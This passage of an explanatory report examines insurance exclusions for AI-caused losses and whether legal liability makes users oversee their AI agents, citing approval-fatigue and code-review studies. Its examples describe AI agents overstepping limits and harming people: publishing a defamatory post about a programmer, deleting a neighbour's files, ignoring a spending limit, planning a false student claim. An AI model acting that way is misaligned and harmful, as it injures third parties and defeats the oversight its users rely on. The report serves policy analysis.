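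*AI Exclusions* (Harrington, 2026) quotes Berkley's exclusion as applying to AI use "by any person or entity". The exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI. A self-employed bookkeeper who never used AI could therefore lose cover for relying on a client's invoice without noticing that it was AI-generated. Berkley wrote the exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, fiduciary insurance, and errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. An ordinary sole trader is likely to have only the last of these.

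It is unclear how many customers have these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July, 2,369 of them already in force. These are records of insurers' filings with state regulators, not policies, and an insurer may file a form but use it for only a few customers, or none.

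### Whether home policies exclude AI too

The best evidence that AI exclusions have reached home insurance is one line in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, an association of American insurance agents. It reports that generative AI exclusions "now appear in some states" in homeowners forms and apply to personal injury arising from AI-generated content. It does not name the states or the insurers.

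In insurance, "personal injury" means wrongs such as libel and invasion of privacy, not physical harm. An exclusion limited to personal injury would therefore still leave the flooded basement covered. The article also suggests that home insurance is a minor target. Its source, the data company Insuraviews, counted 178 exclusion filings of every kind for homeowners policies in early 2026, against 5,498 for commercial umbrella and excess policies.

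A personal umbrella policy pays when a claim exceeds the limit of a home or car policy, and it covers some wrongs that those policies leave out. ISO revised its standard umbrella form in 2026, adding wording on cannabis and delivery apps. PropertyCasualty360's *Personal Umbrella Liability Policy DL 98 01 05 26 Contract Analysis* (2026) reproduces 23 numbered liability exclusions from the form, none of which mentions AI. An insurer can still attach its own AI endorsement.

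There is even less evidence about renters insurance and personal cyber insurance, which covers households against online fraud and similar attacks. The Big “I” article and Rosanes's report mention no AI exclusions in either type of policy, but they did not review every policy. For business cyber policies, *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* (Maschke, Nelson and Simek) finds that insurers have mostly kept covering AI-related attacks. Insurers may not treat household policies the same way.

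In Britain, Hiscox (2026) defines "artificial intelligence" in its home policy to include algorithms that perform tasks or actions. Its 2024 wording already used the term. A definition does not remove any cover by itself. Hiscox prints defined terms in bold, so a customer can search the liability section and the exclusions for the phrase to see how it affects cover.

### How a side business can fall between two policies

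The commercial exclusions can affect sole traders who don't think of themselves as commercial customers. For example, a yoga teacher who works from home probably has a home policy that excludes claims by her students. To fill that gap, she might buy a general liability policy or a businessowners policy, which is a package for small firms. Trades Coverage found AI exclusions in filings for both kinds of policy.

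Suppose her agent, which handles her class bookings and controls the studio's heating, sets the heating far too high, and a student faints and is injured. Her home insurer can refuse to pay because the injury arose from a business. If her commercial policy includes CG 40 47, that insurer can refuse because the injury arose from AI, which could leave her with no cover under either policy.

The commercial policy would not cover claims arising from her private errands either, because ISO's standard form insures a sole owner only for the conduct of the business. If she uses one agent for both household groceries and business bookings, whether the policy applies depends on which task caused the claim.

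Another option is to add business cover to the home policy, for example with ISO's HO 07 01 endorsement. Its liability cover generally adds to the home policy's own, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Home Business Insurance Coverage HO 07 01 03 22 Contract Analysis* (2025). CG 40 47 changes only commercial general liability policies, so its exclusion would not apply to this endorsement unless the insurer added similar wording. That could be a good reason for a small business run from home to choose the endorsement over a separate policy, if the insurer offers it for that type of business.

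### How far "arising out of" reaches

American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, even in an exclusion. In *Taurus Holdings v. U.S. Fidelity* (2005), cities had sued a gun maker over the costs of gun violence, and its insurers refused to defend it because the policies excluded injuries arising out of its products. Florida's Supreme Court agreed with the insurers, holding that the phrase is broader than "caused by" and requires only some causal connection beyond coincidence. But South Carolina's Supreme Court read the phrase in an exclusion to mean "caused by" in *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual* (1993).

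If the yoga teacher's agent books a student into Tuesday's class and the student slips on a wet floor, a court following *Taurus* could call the booking a coincidence. The student would not have been there without the agent, but the booking had nothing to do with the floor. If the agent had also cancelled the cleaner, the insurer would have a strong case for refusing to pay in Florida and a reasonable one in South Carolina.

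Some insurers use even broader wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. An insurer could try to apply that exclusion to the wet-floor claim just because an agent made the booking.

An insurer that relies on an exclusion must normally prove that it applies, and courts resolve real doubts about its wording in the policyholder's favour. In Britain, section 69 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies a similar rule to any ambiguous term in a consumer contract. In many American states, an insurer must also defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. If the student sues over both a cancelled cleaner and a broken handrail, the insurer may have to defend the teacher on both claims, even if it later pays only for the handrail.

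Policyholder Pulse adds that courts may reject a reading that "swallows" the cover a customer paid for. Harrington illustrates this by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "computers" in Berkley's exclusion, which would leave almost nothing insured. The argument is strong against Berkley's wording when a business uses AI in everything it does, but weaker against CG 40 48, which leaves cover for injury and property damage intact. Insurance Journal reports that no leading case has yet decided how to read any of these exclusions.

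### Three claims under four policies

The table shows how the standard wording applies to three claims, assuming the user is legally liable. The first two columns concern a private person, and the last two concern a sole trader acting in her business.

| Claim | US homeowners form | Same form plus umbrella | Commercial policy with CG 40 47 | Commercial policy with CG 40 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
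| An agent publishes a defamatory post | No cover | Probably covered | Probably no cover | Probably no cover |
| An agent unlocks the wrong door and an intruder injures someone | Probably covered | Probably covered, up to a higher limit | Probably no cover | Probably covered |
| An agent buys a $1,900 espresso machine by mistake | No cover | No cover | No cover | No cover |

The standard homeowners form does not cover defamation, because a damaged reputation is neither bodily injury nor property damage. The umbrella form does, including defamation in social media posts, according to PropertyCasualty360. Umbrella policies often have a $250 deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. If a court awarded $40,000 to someone like Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, an umbrella insurer with that deductible would pay $39,750.

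The umbrella form excludes material that the policyholder published, or had someone publish, "with knowledge of its falsity". A user who never read her agent's post did not know it was false, so she should keep her cover. If she later reads it, realises it is untrue and leaves it online, the insurer has a much better argument for refusing to pay. The Big "I" reports personal injury exclusions for AI-generated content. Any such exclusion would defeat the claim whether or not she had read the post.

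For the second claim, suppose the user rents her basement flat to a long-term tenant. She asks her agent to let a plumber into the laundry room, and it unlocks the tenant's door as well. An intruder walks in, breaks a television and knocks the tenant down. The injury and the broken television both fall within the insuring clause of the homeowners policy, and the business exclusion has an exception for renting out part of a home in this way.

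She would probably lose that cover if the person in the flat had booked it through Airbnb. The 2022 form counts "home-sharing host activities" as a business, and the exception for ordinary rentals does not apply to them. The umbrella policy also covers wrongful entry into a home, but only by the owner or landlord, or someone acting for them. That part of the policy would not apply if the agent had instead unlocked the house of a neighbour who had shared his door code.

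A claim for the espresso machine fails under every policy because the user has lost money without hurting anyone, so an AI exclusion makes no difference. She has to rely on the shop's returns policy or a card refund. Some insurers now sell home cyber endorsements that cover online fraud. These might pay if a thief had hijacked the agent, but not for a misread bundle offer.

A mistaken purchase can still lead to a covered claim if it hurts someone. If the agent orders an industrial drain cleaner instead of a household one and it burns a guest's hands, that is a bodily injury, and the homeowners policy would probably cover the claim. A yoga teacher whose policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion would probably have no cover if a student suffered the same burns.

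### The insurers' reasons

Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, and almost none exist for generative AI. LaPorte (2026), in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, says this is the main reason insurers exclude it. LaPorte works for a security company that benefits from such worries, but the law firm Fenwick reports similar concerns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. Fenwick adds that insurers cite the opacity of AI systems and the possibility of large-scale harm. Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers would refuse to cover a business at all.

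Many losses at once are harder for an insurer to cover than the same losses spread over time. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 users, and each year one in 1,000 has a $20,000 claim. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about $2 million every year, or $20 per customer. Now suppose that all the users rely on the same model, which causes no claims for 49 years, and in the fiftieth a faulty update causes 5,000 claims. The average is still $2 million a year, but the insurer must find $100 million in one year. It has to hold enough money for that year or buy insurance of its own, and either option raises the cost of cover above that average.

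The risk of many losses at once is a better reason for limiting cover than the lack of past claims, since an insurer can charge extra for uncertainty. But it does not justify excluding a claim for one flooded basement or one injured yoga student. According to Harrington, Chubb covers some AI losses but excludes incidents that cause "widespread" losses simultaneously. A customer would still be covered for an isolated mistake, but not for a bad update that affected everyone.

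Regulators have rarely blocked requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. LaPorte reports that they have approved more than 80% of them. Insuraviews found that only about 41% had been approved in early 2026, but fewer than 1% had been rejected, so many were probably still awaiting a decision. When regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

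Business customers can sometimes negotiate the policy wording. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises them to ask for exceptions for incidental use of AI and for ordinary negligence. A private person buying home insurance online usually has to take the standard wording or choose another insurer.

### Policies that cover AI expressly

A few insurers sell policies or endorsements that expressly cover AI, mostly for companies, but Fenwick describes them as at an early stage and not widely adopted. Munich Re has insured AI developers against their products' poor performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and it assesses a customer's AI system first. QBE offers a narrower benefit that pays fines under the EU's AI Act, up to 2.5% of the policy limit, according to Harrington. None of these products would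 help a private person whose Dot deleted a neighbour's files.

Sole traders also have few options. Trades Coverage found no standalone product from a state-licensed insurer that restores the cover contractors lose under AI exclusions. By contrast, when insurers began excluding cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance.

Neither Fenwick nor Harrington describes a policy that pays only if a person approved the agent's action. Insurers could add such conditions, however. The Insuraviews presenters expect some insurers to exempt "disclosed and auditable AI use" from their AI exclusions. A sole trader might then have to tell her insurer which agent she uses and keep its logs. The insurer could also require her to leave certain approval settings on.

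Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer cannot refuse a claim because a policyholder broke a term meant to reduce a particular risk if she shows that the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely. Suppose a policy required a user to approve all her AI agent's emails and purchases, and she turned off both approval settings. If the agent then sent a libellous email to her neighbour's employer, the insurer could refuse to pay. If it flooded the neighbour's basement with the sprinklers, the insurer could not refuse on that ground, because approving emails and purchases would not have made the flood less likely.

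## Incentives: does exposure make users oversee their agents?

Insurance protects users and the people their agents harm, but economists have long objected that someone who won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. The same objection applies to any rule that moves the loss from the user to the provider. A user who may owe her neighbour $2,000 for deleted files has a reason to check what her agent is about to delete, and the argument is that she will stop checking if she is no longer liable.

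This deterrence argument has four premises: users know they are exposed, they can tell risky actions from safe ones, checking reduces harm, and the loss a check is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking. Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument by comparing users who are liable for their agents with users who aren't. There is evidence on each premise, though much of it comes from studies of programmers.

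### A model of when users check

A user who cares only about money will check an action if

c < s(1 − i) · p · d · L

In this formula, c is the cost of the check, L is the loss if the action goes wrong, p is the chance that it does, and d is the chance that the check catches the error. The law puts a share s of the loss on the user, and her insurer pays a fraction i of that share.

In the earlier example of a one-minute check (c = $0.50, p = 1/1,000, d = 0.5 and L = $2,000), the check prevents $1.00 of expected loss, so a user who bears the whole loss will check. If the law puts only 40% of the loss on her, checking saves her $0.40, so she won't check. If she bears all of it but her insurer pays 90%, checking saves her $0.10, and she won't check either. The Hand test compares the cost with the full $1.00, so in both cases a court could call her careless for skipping a check that would cost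 her more than it saves her.

The formula holds only if she can pay in full. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out that people ignore any liability beyond their assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his point to AI companies, but it applies equally to a student with $800 in the bank. If a court could never collect more than that from her, a check saves her $0.40.

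It also assumes that the victim finds out who caused the loss. A gym member who drops down a waitlist will rarely learn that a stranger's agent caused it. If victims trace and claim for only one loss in three, a check saves even a wealthy, uninsured user about $0.33.

Other omitted factors give users more reason to check. An agent that can delete the neighbour's files can usually delete the user's own. The user may also value the neighbour's friendship, want to avoid a lawsuit whatever its outcome, or fear prosecution, since she can't pass a criminal sentence on to an insurer. Many users therefore have reasons to check that don't depend on who pays damages.

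### What users believe about their liability

Liability can change a user's behaviour only if she expects it. According to TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’*, one in seven Britons fear an AI agent could get them into legal trouble, which suggests that most people either don't know about the risk or don't worry about it.

Surveys about shopping agents have found similar results. In one reported by Chain Store Age, 50.8% of consumers said the AI platform should be responsible for unauthorised or mistaken purchases by AI, 23.2% chose the retailer or brand, and 18.7% were willing to accept responsibility themselves. YouGov found no consensus among Americans, although those likely to use shopping agents most often named the company offering the AI service.

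Most of these answers concern who ought to pay, and someone can think OpenAI ought to pay while knowing that it isn't liable under its contract. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* comes closer to measuring what people think will happen. It finds that consumers expect the AI platform to be responsible for an agent's mistaken purchase. OpenAI's terms will surprise some of them, and greater liability won't make users more careful until they know about it.

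Even a user who knows this area of law couldn't calculate her share of a loss her agent causes, because juries may decide it unpredictably. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner shares a web server with his neighbour's online electronics store. The restaurant owner asks an agent to fix his slow website, and it frees up space by deleting the store's data, which costs the neighbour $100,000.

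The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. Across all the cases, they gave the AI some fault in 97 of 389 valid answers. The researchers then told them that software cannot bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of those 97 answers, the jurors moved some of the AI's share to the user, the victim or both.

Much of that movement came from scaling up everyone's share in proportion. But in about a quarter of the answers, participants gave the user or victim a larger share than proportional scaling would explain. One participant had put 35% on the user, 40% on the company and 15% on the AI. With the AI excluded, that participant raised the user's share to 45% and lowered the company's to 30%.

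*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people blamed the user less once the story included a developer. A user's share of the blame may therefore depend on whether the provider is also in court. Real jurors hear lawyers and deliberate together, which could reduce some of this variation. But a user deciding whether to open a list of files can't know in advance who will be in court or how a jury will divide the blame.

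### Telling risky actions from safe ones

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who did not work in software and so were closer to ordinary users. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participant had asked for.

Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven actions. They were selective, with 88% letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it post publicly that they were travelling. Some may have wanted the extra help, and nobody's real accounts were at risk. Still, 35% let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet unrelated to the task.

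Those participants read plain descriptions of each action, but many real approval requests are much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever code the script contains. A user can't pick out the dangerous request if they all look alike, however much she stands to lose.

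### Whether checking catches errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the company's coding agent with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

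Anthropic published these figures to defend making the automated check the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better.

Even users who are motivated to check an agent's work can miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with basic Python skills supervise a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the checks participants could run but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A penalty gives users no reason to check again if they are sure they have checked properly.

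Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. But effort may also help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. If liability made people take longer, it might prevent some errors.

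The table shows the model's results with these catch rates and the other numbers unchanged. The studies used different tasks, so the rates don't show which group was most careful.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Expected loss prevented | Is a $0.50 check worth it to a user who bears the whole loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 50% | $1.00 | Yes |
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | $1.19 | Yes |
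| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | $0.79 | Yes |
| Anthropic, all sessions | 13.6% | $0.27 | No |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | About 5% | $0.10 | No |

If the law put only 40% of the loss on the user, the check would not be worth $0.50 in any row.

Low catch rates could also help a careless user in court, because they make it harder for the neighbour to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Users would then have less legal incentive to look for errors that are harder to see.

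Driving studies suggest that even a bigger personal stake doesn't ensure attention. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on 20 drivers who used cars with driver assistance for a month. They drove on public roads, where inattention could have killed them. Drivers whose cars could both steer and control their speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning.

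Even users who watch their agents may not step in when something goes wrong. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested 76 drivers on a track in a car that drove itself very reliably until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to react.

If fear of a crash doesn't keep drivers alert, fear of a $2,000 claim is unlikely to keep someone watching an agent sort files. The comparison with driving is weaker when the agent pauses for approval, because the user then has time to think.

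The effect of reminders also seems to wear off. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of the next 24 hidden defects when they had just seen the agent fail visibly, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they give little reason to expect much from a liability clause that the user accepted months earlier.

### Whether a check is worth its cost

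Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. At $0.50 a minute, that is about seven cents per request. With their 60% catch rate and the model's other numbers, checking a few clear requests a day would be worthwhile even for someone whose insurer paid 90% of the loss, because each check would still save her about 12 cents.

Programmers may face hundreds of permission requests in a session, and many stop reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, one interviewee admitted approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Another complained that close supervision turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

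Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API are irreversible. The study also found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some approvals with watching and stepping in.

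In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) likewise found that developers set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, monitor it and review the results. Counting only approvals would miss most of this oversight.

It is hard to establish whether people relax because the agent has earned their trust or because they are bored. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Their approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues suspect habit, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code would justify more approvals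 and fewer comments.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that users review more carefully when a decision seems worth their attention, which supports a limited version of the deterrence argument. Liability could plausibly influence a few deliberate choices, such as which accounts to connect, what limit to set and whether to accept a plan. It is unlikely to make users more careful when they are approving dozens of requests in one evening.

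### How liability can make oversight worse

Holding users liable for what they approve gives providers a reason to ask for approval more often, because a provider that can point to the user's approval has a better defence. Every additional request adds to users' alert fatigue, and some respond by switching requests off. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

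Nervous users may choose to get the extra approval requests. One group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked them about. The group that was asked about every action approved 40%, though the comparison is imperfect because the two groups didn't see exactly the same requests. Both groups felt equally in control.

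The law also gives users some reasons not to read their agents' logs or check their work. A user who reads her agent's plan to falsely claim that she is a student may commit fraud by approving it. If she discovers that her agent's blog post is false, she may lose her umbrella insurance cover if she leaves it online.

That would usually be bad advice. Failing to look is evidence of negligence, and American criminal courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. None of these studies shows users avoiding logs for legal reasons, and most people don't know enough law to do that. Lawmakers could still reduce the temptation not to look by protecting users who read the log, find a problem and promptly correct or report it, as Andrew Bird did with the gym's booking system.

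Liability may also lead people to give up useful agents. In Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026), no more than 11% of 322 Americans would let AI make purchase decisions, even for household supplies. In a British survey reported by SecurityBrief UK, 44% would not trust a shopping agent however much it saved them. Neither survey shows that liability is the cause. The British respondents worried about an agent buying things without asking and about linking it to a bank account, and they might feel the same if the law protected them completely.

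Giving up an agent is sometimes the right decision. With the model's numbers, each action has an expected harm of $2.00 if the user doesn't check it. If she does, the check plus the remaining harm costs $1.50. If each action saves her only $1.20 of her time and she bears the whole loss, she will stop using the agent, and everyone is better off. But if the provider could cut the error rate to one in 4,000 by spending $0.10 per action, the total cost would fall to $0.60 and the agent would be worth using. A rule that puts the whole loss on users gives the provider little reason to spend that $0.10, unless enough customers leave.

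### Liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put losses on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost, because that party has the best reason and opportunity to avoid them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar principle for AI agents. It would make providers responsible when an agent acts outside its authorised scope or ignores a withdrawn permission, and when required logs are missing.

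Anthropic's test shows why this often points to the provider. In the model, an automated check that catches 89% of errors prevents $1.78 of expected loss per action, compared with $0.27 for the human testers. The automated check uses little extra computing. Even if its advantage were much smaller outside coding, few users could match it for the price.

But the principle can also apply to the victim. If the neighbour could have backed up his records for a few dollars a month, he may have been the person who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. The mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues seem to have reasoned this way. Once they could no longer assign blame to the AI, they put an average of 41% of the blame on the store owner, who had ignored two emails recommending free backups.

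Courts would also struggle to work out the cheapest precaution in each case, and a trial about it could cost far more than $2,000. Calabresi's approach works better for writing rules about whole categories of loss. For example, a legislature could decide that providers always pay when an agent exceeds a spending limit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the further objection that neither developers nor users fully control an autonomous system, so both should share liability.

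### Provider liability with a duty of care left on users

Under this design, the provider would pay when its agent made a mistake, whether or not the provider had been careless. The user would still pay for her own carelessness, such as giving the agent the wrong folder or restarting the app to get around a safeguard. In the espresso case, the provider would cover the loss because the agent ignored the $300 limit, but the user would cover it if she had typed $3,000 by mistake.

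Splitting the loss this way fits the evidence on attention better than leaving all of it with the user. The user stays responsible for a few choices that depend on things only she knows, while the provider is responsible for the errors that people miss on the fiftieth request. The provider can also spread the cost across all its customers.

Companies could reply that subscriptions would cost more, that cautious providers would remove useful features, and that careful users would pay for careless ones. *Governing AI Agents* warns that companies such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building agents for specialised fields if those agents had to meet a higher standard.

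Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower change for the United States. If a company and a user had both been careless with generative AI, the victim could collect full compensation from either one. Companies might fear that jurors would invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. In the experiment, however, few participants who learned about such a rule changed their findings enough to trigger or avoid it.

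The proposal would help victims more than users. A user who paid the whole sum would face the same problem as in California, where the company's contract may cap what she can recover from the company. To make the rule fair to her, legislators would also have to stop the company from applying that cap to her claim.

### Safe harbours for users who keep set limits

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions. A legislature could, for example, bar negligence claims against a private user who had set a firm spending limit, kept the agent out of other people's files and saved its log. The user would know in advance how to avoid liability, and she would do most of the work once, while setting up the agent, when she is most likely to be paying attention.

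Yan's results suggest that a safe harbour should count only limits that the software enforces without asking the user. When participants set their own rules, the agent carried out 148 excessive actions, 133 of which they had personally approved. Their "never" rules blocked 31 actions automatically. A safe harbour that accepted an "ask me first" setting would therefore protect many users who went on to approve the harm.

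Those limits need reliable software. Yan also built a program that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, so that one rule can cover many tools. In a simulation, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in a category the user had banned, so an agent could still delete the neighbour's files even if its user met every condition.

The strongest objection to the safe harbour is that the neighbour could go uncompensated. If the user is protected because she chose the right settings, and nobody else is liable in her place, he bears the $2,000 loss. Britain's immunity for users-in-charge avoids this because an insurer still pays the victim. A safe harbour for agents would need a similar arrangement, so it works best alongside provider liability or insurance.

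### Compulsory insurance

If a liable user has no money, the victim gets nothing unless the user is insured. Someone too poor to pay damages has little reason to buy insurance against them, so the law has to make it compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about companies that build the most advanced AI, and cites evidence from other fields that mandates can improve outcomes.

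Insurance weakens the user's incentive to check. An insurer could restore some of that incentive with a deductible, but in the model the deductible would have to exceed $1,000 before a $0.50 check was worthwhile for the user, and few households would want such a policy. The insurer could also charge more for riskier settings or make certain settings a condition of cover. A condition that limits what the agent can reach would probably prevent more harm than one that requires the user to approve every action, because people so often approve requests without reading them.

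The incentives are better if the provider buys the insurance, because the provider controls the error rate and would pay higher premiums if its agents caused more claims. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond (a sum set aside for claims) before certification.

That would not apply to someone running OpenClaw at home with a free model. A legislature could require that person to buy insurance, but the people most likely to ignore the requirement would include those who can't afford to pay for the harm their agents cause.
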